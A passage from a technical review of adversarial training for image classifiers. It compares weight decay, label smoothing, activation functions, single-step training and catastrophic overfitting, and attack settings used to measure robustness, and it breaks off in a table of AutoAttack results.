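| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 84.06% | 52.67% |
| 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 83.75% | 49.69% |

These results support 5 × 10⁻⁴, but the peak is suspiciously sharp. Going from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ adds 4.45 points, about as much as Pang and colleagues gained under PGD-10 by going from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. The choice of checkpoint may explain this. Du and colleagues generally keep the model from one epoch after the first learning rate cut, which suits their default weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ but may not suit the other values.

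Chance may also play a part. Nine of the ten accuracies in the table match a whole number of images out of 1,280, which suggests that Du and colleagues tested on 1,280 images instead of the full 10,000. If so, each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) tested a wider range of weight decays, with 17 values from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻³, each a third larger than the last. They trained WRN-28-10 models on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. With low weight decay the networks showed robust overfitting, and with high weight decay they could not fit the training images well enough to become robust. The best value, 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, still allowed some overfitting.

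The exact optimal weight decay is uncertain. In two other experiments with the same network, epsilon and number of epochs, the best value was 1.58 × 10⁻³, two steps higher on their grid. A "tuned" weight decay reported in a paper may be one of several values that perform about equally well.

### Adaptive weight decay

Ghiasi and colleagues went on to replace the fixed weight decay with one that changes at every update. If g is the gradient of the loss, they set

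$$d_t = \lambda\,\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|\theta_t\|}$$

and smooth the result slightly over time. The pull toward zero, whose size is d‖θ‖, is then always about λ times as strong as the gradient. When gradients are large, the weight decay increases, and when they are small, it eases off. The rule needs almost no extra computation, but someone still has to choose λ.

The best fixed weight decay was compared with the best λ on six datasets, at an epsilon of 8/255. The datasets include Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes), FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and Flowers.

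| Dataset | Network | Best fixed weight decay | AutoAttack, fixed | AutoAttack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 45.19% | 50.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 22.53% | 27.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 16.73% | 19.74% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.16% | 47.10% |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet-18 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 78.73% | 79.24% |
| Flowers | ResNet-18 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 32.35% | 39.22% |

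On CIFAR-10, the adaptive rule also raised clean accuracy from 84.31% to 87.08% and reduced the final weight norm from 35.58 to 7.11. In layers followed by batch normalization, weights that are five times smaller get relative updates about 25 times larger at the same learning rate.

The 4.84-point gain from adaptive weight decay on CIFAR-10 probably depends on the learning rate schedule. Ghiasi and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowered Gowal and colleagues' result by 3.31 points on the same kind of network. Adaptive weight decay reached 50.03%, close to the 50.80% Gowal and colleagues got with a piecewise schedule, so it may mostly offset the loss from the cosine schedule. The comparison is rough because Ghiasi and colleagues also used a shorter training attack and held out 5,000 training images for validation.

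Training length also matters. In a separate set of runs, the best fixed weight decay gave 48.0% after 50 epochs but only 45.7% after 200. The adaptive rule gave 49.5% and 50.0%, so its lead grew from 1.5 to 4.3 points. With each approach trained for its best number of epochs, the lead would be 3.2 points.

The gains are largest where robust overfitting is a problem. When Ghiasi and colleagues varied epsilon on CIFAR-10, the adaptive rule gained 0.5 points at 2/255, where overfitting is mild, and 4.9 points at 8/255. The gain was 0.13 points on ImageNet, where they report that their models underfit.

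### Label smoothing

Label smoothing discourages the network from becoming overconfident. It takes probability s from the correct class and spreads it over either all the classes or only the incorrect ones, depending on the implementation. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the correct class's target is therefore 0.91 or 0.90, respectively. The difference is small, and papers seldom specify which version they use.

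Pang and colleagues tried four strengths on two networks.

| Smoothing | ResNet-18, PGD-10 | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, PGD-10 | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58% | 48.51% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.1 | 54.04% | 48.76% | 56.88% | 52.74% |
| 0.2 | 54.22% | 49.20% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| 0.3 | 54.34% | 49.24% | 57.55% | 52.70% |
| 0.4 | 54.13% | 48.83% | 57.63% | 52.71% |

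Every smoothed model beats its baseline under AutoAttack, by 0.25 to 0.81 points. All eight comparisons rely on only two baseline runs, so the gain is likely but its size is uncertain.

On WRN-34-10, accuracy under PGD-10 keeps rising up to a label smoothing of 0.4, whereas accuracy under AutoAttack peaks at 0.2. This could be a sign of gradient masking (also called obfuscated gradients). Pang and colleagues warn of this risk, and their tests on ResNet-18, using 1,000-step PGD with ten restarts, support the warning. A smoothing of 0.4 raised accuracy from 52.31% to 52.96% when the attack maximized cross-entropy, but lowered it slightly, from 50.55% to 50.44%, when the attack used the Carlini–Wagner loss. A smoothing of 0.2 improved accuracy against both attacks, by 0.61 and 0.35 points respectively, so its benefit is more believable.

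Gowal and colleagues found no improvement from label smoothing when they trained with 500,000 extra images. They had expected it to help because a classifier had labelled those images, some of them wrongly, and smoothing should make wrong labels less harmful.

### Activation functions

Most adversarially trained networks use ReLU, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Smooth alternatives avoid the jump, for example

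$$\mathrm{softplus}(x) = \log(1+e^x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

SiLU is also called Swish. Xie and colleagues argued for smooth activation functions based on experiments on ImageNet. As Gowal and colleagues summarize the argument, smoother gradients should help the training attack find harder examples and lead to better weight updates.

Pang and colleagues compared eight activation functions on ResNet-18.

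| Activation | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 82.52% | 53.58% |
| Leaky ReLU | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 82.11% | 53.25% |
| GELU | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 80.42% | 52.21% |
| Softplus | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 82.80% | 54.30% |
| ELU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 82.17% | 52.08% |
| CELU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 81.37% | 51.37% |
| SELU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.88% | 49.53% |
| Tanh | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.13% | 49.12% |

They lowered the weight decay for the last four because those networks did much worse at 5 × 10⁻⁴. This was reasonable, but it makes the ranking hard to interpret, since low weight decay is associated with poor robustness. Pang and colleagues suggest that functions with negative outputs perform worse than ReLU. Of these, only Leaky ReLU and GELU were trained with the same weight decay as ReLU, and Leaky ReLU is just 0.33 points behind.

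Pang and colleagues conclude that smooth activations make small networks more robust, but Gowal and colleagues found that smoothness did not reliably help. In their experiments on WRN-28-10, SiLU beat ReLU by 0.8 points without extra images and by 1.13 points with them, but the order of the other functions changed between the two settings. They still consider ReLU a good choice.

The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions. GELU is smooth but scores 1.37 points lower than ReLU in the table, so Pang and colleagues' case for smoothness rests on softplus alone. With TRADES on ResNet-18, softplus added 1.39 points under AutoAttack. With the standard loss, it added 0.51 points on WRN-34-10 and 0.38 on WRN-34-20, and with TRADES on those two networks, its effect ranged from a gain of 0.08 to a loss of 0.44. Pang and colleagues infer that smooth functions help smaller networks more.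 They didn't test SiLU, so their results can't confirm or contradict the one clear gain Gowal and colleagues found.

Smooth activations can also do worse than ReLU when the training recipe doesn't suit them. Du and colleagues trained smooth versions of two networks as baselines for DS-Net. On WRN-34-10, the smooth version scored 46.27% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.01% for the ReLU version. Its clean accuracy was also lower, at 78.03% compared with 86.32%. None of the smooth networks that Pang and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ lost nearly that much clean accuracy, so the recipe was probably a poor fit for these baselines.

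Several small changes can gain less together than the sum of their separate gains. On WRN-34-10, Pang and colleagues gained 0.51 points from softplus and 0.55 from a smoothing of 0.1, but only 0.82 from both together. On WRN-34-20, adding the same smoothing to softplus gained just 0.02 points.

### A search over many settings

Changing one setting at a time can miss combinations that work well together. For *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) instead trained 19,208 configurations, using about 50,000 GPU hours. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ResNet-18 on SVHN and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

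Their main question was whether ordinary training and the adversarial training that follows it should use the same learning rate, momentum and batch size. With two candidate values for each setting, choosing them separately for each phase increases the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560.

Mendes and colleagues report that using separate settings for the first and second phases can cut adversarial error by up to 43% in relative terms, for example from 60% to about 34%. This is the largest reduction in a comparison that allows any settings in the first phase, including bad ones. A team that had started with a poor learning rate, for instance, could gain a lot by changing it for the second phase.

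A team that tunes its settings carefully should expect much less. Mendes and colleagues found that the best separate configuration had 5% lower adversarial error than the best shared one, as a geometric mean across datasets, epsilons and phase lengths. An error of 60% would become 57%. This estimate may be slightly too high, because the separate search includes every shared configuration and has eight times as many chances to find a lucky run.

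Where the gains were largest, the better models used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. This makes sense if a network that already classifies clean images needs only small changes to become robust.

In the same search, results from training with five or ten PGD steps correlated strongly with results from twenty steps, usually above 90%. A team could therefore reduce the compute needed for tuning by comparing settings with a short attack and saving the long one for the final model. Single-step training was less reliable for this purpose, with correlations as low as 53%.

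Mendes and colleagues searched using runs of at most 16 epochs, so their results can't show which settings work best in the runs of 100 to 200 epochs common on CIFAR-10, which are long enough for robust overfitting to develop. They also left weight decay out of the search, although it had the largest effect on robustness of any setting in several of the experiments above.

### Other datasets and networks

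Pang and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold on other datasets. The best weight decay value clearly differs between datasets. The best fixed values that Ghiasi and colleagues found range from 5 × 10⁻⁷ on SVHN to 5 × 10⁻³ on Flowers, a factor of 10,000. On ImageNet the best was 5 × 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of the usual CIFAR-10 value.

Some of this range may come from differences in other training settings. A higher learning rate makes the same weight decay stronger, and Ghiasi and colleagues give 0.1 as their default rate, while Rice and colleagues used 0.01 on SVHN. The best weight decay also depends on the network. On CIFAR-100, it was 2.1 × 10⁻³ for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 but 5 × 10⁻⁴ for WRN-28-10.

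A whole recipe can still work well on other datasets without being the best one for them. Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and larger networks on CIFAR-10, then used the same settings on other datasets. On SVHN, their WRN-28-10 reached 56.83% robust accuracy, compared with 50.08% for a network of the same size they trained with the standard loss and early stopping. Their improvements over earlier results on CIFAR-100 and under the ℓ2 norm are harder to interpret because the earlier networks were much smaller.

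All the networks in these experiments are convolutional, so the results may not apply to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and often use different optimizers. Even among convolutional networks, a new optimizer can require a new weight decay. Ghiasi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 with ASAM, an optimizer that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. With the weight decay they had chosen for SGD, the network scored 22.55% under AutoAttack. After they searched again and raised it to 2.8 × 10⁻³, the network scored 26.38%.

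## Single-step training and sudden loss of robustness

Training with a single-step attack takes two gradient computations per weight update, compared with eleven for the usual ten-step attack. However, the model can lose all its robustness to PGD, often within a single epoch, while still resisting the attack it trains on. Whether this happens depends jointly on epsilon, the step size, the schedule and the number of epochs, and sometimes on the seed.

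### The random start

Researchers had long dismissed single-step training because networks trained with FGSM had no defence against multi-step attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it by starting each attack from a random point:

1. Draw a starting change for every colour value, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the shifted image and move every value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
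3. Clip any value that has left the allowed range.

Suppose ε is 8/255, α is 10/255 and the gradient is positive. A value that starts at −5/255 ends at +5/255, inside the limit. One that starts at +3/255 reaches +13/255, and clipping reduces it to +8/255.

Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 and tested them using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The last column below is derived from the starting range and the step size.

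| Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Values that end at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 50% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 62.5% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 100% |

A step of 16/255 can cross the whole allowed range, so every value ends at the limit wherever it started, as in plain FGSM. Both runs collapsed. The starting point doesn't have to be random, since reusing the previous batch's perturbations gave 42.37%.

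The run with a step of 10/255 took 12 minutes. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%, 4.63 points higher than the 10/255 run. Wong and colleagues describe their method as equally effective as PGD training, which fits the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published but not Wong and colleagues' own PGD result.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting. In an example from *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a random start and three seeds. On average, the models correctly classified 84.12% of clean images and 0.06% of images attacked with PGD-10, but 92.10% of images attacked with FGSM, so the single-step attack was making images easier to classify.

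A single-step attack works when the loss keeps rising along the step. In a collapsed network, the loss rises and then falls, so the attack steps past the high-loss region and produces an image the network handles well. Training on these images does little to correct the problem. PGD takes shorter steps and finds the high-loss region.

Catastrophic overfitting appears as a gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy on the same images. Wong and colleagues saw PGD accuracy collapse on the training data as well as the test data, so running PGD on a few training batches is enough to detect it. FGSM accuracy will not reveal it on any data, and clean accuracy may barely change. Detecting robust overfitting requires held-out images, because it is a gap between training and test accuracy under the same attack.

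Catastrophic overfitting develops faster than robust overfitting, which takes many epochs. In an FGSM run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked batch by batch, the first warning sign appeared at about batch 3,775, in the tenth epoch, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks had visibly diverged by about batch 3,825.

Robustness can sometimes recover after a collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* describes an experiment in which training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred.

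In that 2020 work, the runs started FGSM from the clean image. They lost and regained robustness several times but were still robust at the end. Ordinary random-start training failed after about 15,000 batches and did not recover.

### Epsilon, step size and length of training

If each batch holds 128 images, a collapse after 15,000 batches comes at about epoch 38, so a run of 15 or 30 epochs would end before it and could look safe. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) puts the collapse at about epoch 20 with plain FGSM and about epoch 70 with a random start. The random start delays the collapse in these runs, but a schedule much longer than 70 epochs would still reach it.

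When Rice and colleagues used a long piecewise schedule for single-step training, the step size of 10/255 recommended for a short cyclic schedule led to a collapse in robustness, so they reduced it to 7/255. This lowered the share of colour values that end at the perturbation limit from 62.5% to about 44%.

In the supplement to *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested random-start training on CIFAR-10 at two epsilons and with several schedules. They used the same epsilon for training and evaluation.

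| Epsilon | Schedule | PGD-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Cyclic, 15 epochs | 43.7% |
| 8/255 | 110 epochs, cuts at 100 and 105 | 41.26% at the best checkpoint, 0.02% at the last |
| 16/255 | Cyclic, 15 epochs | 0% |
| 16/255 | 110 epochs, cuts at 100 and 105 | 20.43% at the best checkpoint, 0.00% at the last (means of three runs) |

The 110-epoch schedule has the same length and learning-rate cuts as Pang and colleagues' default. Someone who swapped a single-step attack into that recipe to save time could end up with a final model that has lost its robustness, and a paper that reported only the best checkpoint would not show the loss.

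Stopping early preserves some robustness but has drawbacks. Zhao and colleagues saw robustness collapse at epoch 8 of a 30-epoch run at epsilon 16/255. The model they kept by stopping early had 60.1% clean accuracy and 15.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. Early stopping also requires a PGD evaluation after every epoch, which uses up part of the time that single-step training saves.

The epsilon at which collapse begins depends on the dataset. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found that random-start training failed at 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and at 6/255 on SVHN. They also write that it failed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results show 46.08% at that epsilon and a collapse starting at 10/255.

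### N-FGSM

Their remedy, N-FGSM, uses more noise and drops the clipping:

1. Draw noise for every colour value, uniformly between −2ε and 2ε, and add it to the image.
2. Compute the gradient at the noisy image.
3. Move every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Train on the result without clipping it back to within ε of the clean image.

At ε = 8/255, training can therefore change a colour value by up to 24/255, while the evaluation attack can change it by at most 8/255. Reporting only "ε = 8/255" for such a run omits the larger limit used in training.

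De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, separate from the attack. If the noise is large, clipping removes much of the gradient step, leaving little more than a noisy image. The amount of noise also affects robustness. With a step of 10/255 and no clipping, accuracy under PGD was 0% with noise of up to 4/255 and 49.68% with noise of up to 8/255.

These results count against an earlier explanation of the random start. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start helps by making perturbations shorter on average, because the loss is closer to linear over short distances. With a step of 10/255, the random start does reduce the average squared length to about 79% of plain FGSM's. But N-FGSM increases it to about 233% and is much less prone to collapse.

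De Jorge and colleagues tested epsilons from 2/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and up to 12/255 on SVHN, with three seeds. On a variant of ResNet-18, N-FGSM never collapsed, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.12% at 8/255 and 27.67% at 16/255, compared with 51.33% and 32.22% for ten-step PGD training. On WRN-28-10, they had to change the noise or the step size at the largest epsilons.

### SORA

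SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step size during training. It measures how much the loss flattens along the attack. If the slope falls from s to s′ over a step α, and the loss follows a quadratic curve, the loss peaks at a distance of

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{1 - s'/s}$$

from the start. A ratio s′/s near 1 means that the loss is still rising steadily and a long step is safe. A ratio near zero means that the step has reached the peak, and a negative one means that it has gone past. Each update then works as follows:

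1. Draw a random start between −ε and ε and compute the gradient there.
2. Give every colour value its own step size, drawn uniformly between 0 and the current α*, and move it in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Keep the result within the valid pixel range, without clipping it to ε.
4. Compute the loss on the altered image. The same backward pass gives the gradient for the weights and the new slope s′.
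5. Update a moving average v of the slope ratio, with a weight of 0.05 on the newest batch, and set α* for a later batch to 0.02/(1 − v), up to a maximum of 2ε.

At ε = 8/255, α* is capped at 16/255 and stays at the cap as long as v is above about 0.68. It drops to about 10/255 when v is 0.5 and to about 5/255 when v is zero. The calculation takes almost no extra compute because training already needs both gradients.

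Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at four training epsilons, using three seeds.

| Epsilon | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, PGD-10 | SORA, clean | SORA, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.40% | 66.44% | 87.85% | 66.86% |
| 8/255 | 79.05% | 48.73% | 79.90% | 48.64% |
| 12/255 | 69.36% | 37.54% | 72.18% | 37.32% |
| 16/255 | 61.20% | 29.23% | 67.66% | 27.12% |

Neither method collapsed. SORA kept more clean accuracy at the larger epsilons but was 2.11 points less robust at 16/255. These results provide little evidence about the adaptive step, since at 8/255 SORA used the maximum α* for nearly all of training on CIFAR-10.

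The adaptive step matters more on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, where removing it cut SORA's PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, SORA reached 35.54%, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 50.70% for ten-step PGD training. But Teymourian and colleagues had also used PathMNIST to choose SORA's settings, and raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 cut its PGD-10 accuracy to 19.90%. On TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images for which they did no further tuning, N-FGSM was slightly ahead of SORA under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 3/255 (48.15% to 47.06%). Their ImageNet-100 result, where SORA led 18.56% to 15.52%, comes from a single run.

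### Epsilon overfitting

Teymourian and colleagues argue that a network trained with a fixed attack size can learn to resist changes of that size and little else, which they call epsilon overfitting. The table shows two CIFAR-10 models trained at 8/255 and tested at other epsilons.

| Evaluation epsilon | Plain FGSM training, under FGSM | Plain FGSM training, under PGD | Random start, under FGSM | Random start, under PGD |
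|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 72.47% | 71.76% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.77% | 62.72% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 49.29% | 41.89% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 38.17% | 24.40% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 30.17% | 10.64% |

True robust accuracy can't rise with epsilon, so the jump from 38.17% to 91.33% proves that FGSM fails to find successful attacks on the first model. Someone who tested it only with FGSM at 5/255 would have thought it extremely robust. PGD exposes the failure at any of these epsilons. Testing several epsilons with FGSM takes little compute and can reveal a problem, but it doesn't replace testing with a stronger attack.

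Testing at a single epsilon can also mislead when comparing models that have not collapsed. ATAS, another method with adaptive step sizes, had higher accuracy than SORA under PGD at 3/255 (74.26% vs. 68.97%) but lower accuracy at 13/255 (16.59% vs. 28.45%). Both models were trained at 8/255, so the ranking changed only because the evaluation epsilon did.

It is less clear that varied attack sizes prevent collapse. The 2020 work on shorter changes concluded that diversity among the attacked images was not crucial. In SORA's PathMNIST test, removing the random step sizes barely changed PGD-10 accuracy (45.56% to 45.35%), although the random start remained. A similar test on CIFAR-10, where the adaptive step is mostly inactive, would better show the role of randomness.

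### Failed seeds behind an average

Near a collapse, runs with identical settings can end at about 40% or at zero. Teymourian and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with a random start at 8/255, three times each, and reported the mean and standard deviation under AutoAttack. Suppose that m of n runs survive with a score of s and the rest score zero. Then

$$\text{mean} = \frac{m}{n}\,s, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{s}{n}\sqrt{m(n-m)}$$

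With n = 3, these formulas recover the likely number of survivors.

| Network | AutoAttack, mean ± standard deviation | Likely surviving runs |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 42.48 ± 0.23% | 3 of 3 |
| SENet-18 | 27.49 ± 19.44% | 2 of 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 14.15 ± 20.01% | 1 of 3 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 0 of 3 |

For ResNet-18, one run at 42.45% and two at zero would give exactly the published mean and standard deviation, so probably no model scored near 14%. A reader who saw only the means might conclude that SENet-18 is twice as robust as ResNet-18, when the difference is one failed run. Teymourian and colleagues say that their appendix gives the outcome for each seed, but its tables give only means and standard deviations.

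Zhao and colleagues report failures more directly in a table that counts how many of three runs stayed stable. The table varies the tolerance their method uses to limit how fast the loss may change between epochs. On CIFAR-10 at 12/255, a tolerance of 0.03 gave 33.26% accuracy under AutoAttack with three stable runs, and 0.045 gave 32.86% with two. These scores are so close that, without the run counts, the two settings would look equally good.

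Even three stable runs are weak evidence that a setting is safe. A setting that fails one time in five would pass all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The evidence also applies only to the schedule used, so three stable 15-epoch runs can't rule out a collapse at epoch 70 of a longer schedule. A report of a single-step result near these limits therefore needs to include the score of every run, the step size, the clipping rule, the full learning rate schedule and the epoch of the checkpoint tested.

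## Attack settings used to measure robustness

The collapsed single-step models looked robust under FGSM but had almost no robustness under PGD. Milder versions of this problem also affect ordinary models. An evaluation counts an image as safe when the attack fails on it, but the attack may fail either because no harmful change exists within the limit or because it did not find one that does.

### Why measured accuracy is an upper bound

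Let f(x) be the class a model predicts, and let δᵢ be the change that an attack makes to test image i. True and measured robust accuracy on n images are then

$$R_{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for every } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{measured}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\big]$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An image that resists every allowed change also resists the one the attack tried, so the measured figure can't be lower than the true one, unless a bug lets the attack exceed epsilon.

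If an image counts as safe only when it survives every attack, adding a second attack can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it. For this reason, RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, lists each model's best known robust accuracy beside its standard score, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

Upper bounds on robust accuracy don't establish which of two models is more robust. If model A scores 55% and model B 52%, B may still be more robust, because the attack may work less well on A.

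### Steps, step size, restarts, loss and stopping rule

An attack with too few steps ends before finding the best change it could make to the image. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) re-evaluated a 2019 defence that combines several networks and whose original test used ten PGD steps. On 100 images, the defence's accuracy was 48% with ten steps and 0% with a hundred.

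Adding more steps to PGD eventually helps little if the step size stays fixed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at very small step sizes, which ended with no better result. PGD-1000 may therefore be hardly stronger than PGD-100.

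The way an attack scales its gradient also affects measured robustness. Pintor and colleagues tested one defence with a version of PGD that used the raw gradient, which was so small that the attack's steps barely changed the image. Normalizing the gradient and increasing the steps from 50 to 100 cut accuracy under attack from 77% to 1%.

Restarts protect against an unlucky starting point, but each one requires another full run of the attack. They can also substitute for a better attack. In Croce and Hein's main comparison, the only model whose reported accuracy they couldn't lower had already been tested with PGD using 200 steps and 180 restarts.

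The choice of loss can make an attack fail completely. If z denotes the network's raw class scores and p the probabilities computed from them, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

When the model is almost certain of the correct class y, every term in the gradient is close to zero, and the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the model more certain and the attack weaker without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein demonstrate this on a 2019 CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. An attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while an attack on another loss reduced it to 41.16%.

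That other loss is a version of their difference of logits ratio (DLR), whose basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

where m is the highest score among the wrong classes, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. DLR has its own weak spot, though. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence that rejects suspicious images and gives nearly equal scores to unfamiliar ones, which makes the denominator tiny. There the DLR attack left 20% accuracy and the cross-entropy attack 2%.

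In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 models, changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53% under the same attack. Replacing the best fixed step size with an automatic one lowered average accuracy by only 0.84 points for cross-entropy and 1.94 for DLR. Much of the drop from changing the loss probably comes from a few models with useless cross-entropy gradients.

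The last setting is which image the attack returns when it stops. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the final image even when an earlier one had fooled the model. For one defence, this happened on 23 of 100 test images, so returning the best image instead of the last would have cut its reported robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%.

### Gradient masking

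Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are of little use to an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. The gradients may be zero, as above, or they may be random or too erratic to guide the attack. A defence can cause this by design, for example by including a step that has no derivative. Adversarial training can also cause it by accident, since a network can lower its training loss by making the training attack fail.

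MART, a 2020 loss that treats misclassified training images differently from correctly classified ones, tends to produce a moderate form of gradient masking. Gowal and colleagues used it to train a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10 and extra images. The model's accuracy was 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger suite of attacks. They call this an extreme case. In one of their other comparisons, on a WRN-28-10 trained without extra images, MART beat the standard loss by 51.93% to 50.80% under the stronger suite.

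In a second experiment, they found that masking reversed a ranking. They changed the loss that the training attack maximizes from cross-entropy to the margin loss, which is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class.

| Loss in the training attack | PGD-40 | Strong suite | PGD-40, extra images | Strong suite, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% | 61.46% | 58.41% |
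| Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% | 61.53% | 55.18% |

Of the six loss combinations tried without extra images, margin-loss training ranked first under PGD-40 but fifth under the strong suite. The PGD-40 evaluation also maximized the margin loss, so the model faced much the same attack as in training, which made the evaluation a poor test of resistance to attacks in general.

The strong suite ran automatic PGD with the cross-entropy and DLR losses, using five restarts of 100 steps for each. It then ran a third attack that targets each wrong class in turn, with ten restarts of 200 steps.

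An attack that ignores gradients but beats attacks that use them is a sign of gradient masking. So is an attack that fails with no limit on epsilon, even though it could then turn the image into any other. Pintor and colleagues ran this second check on ten images for each of six published robust models, and the attack failed on at least two images for every model. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. These failures are a reason to suspect the evaluations, but they don't report lower accuracies for these models, and an attack that gets stuck far from an image may still work well close to it.

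### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that the person testing a defence would have no attack settings to tune. It runs four attacks in a fixed order and passes on only the images that have survived so far:

1. Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps.
2. APGD on a targeted version of DLR, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps each.
3. FAB, which looks for the nearest image that changes the prediction instead of the highest loss within epsilon. It also aims at nine classes.
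4. Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries.

APGD sets its step size automatically. The step starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and APGD checks at fixed points whether to halve it. In a 100-step run, these checkpoints are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not halved at that checkpoint. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far. Papers that use APGD therefore don't have to report a step size or schedule, and researchers can't accidentally weaken the attack by choosing a bad one.

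Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows five of their CIFAR-10 results. K-winners-take-all is a 2020 defence with a very erratic loss.

| Model | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
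|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 8/255 | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Rice and colleagues, 8/255 | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% |
| TRADES, 0.031 | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, 0.031 | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
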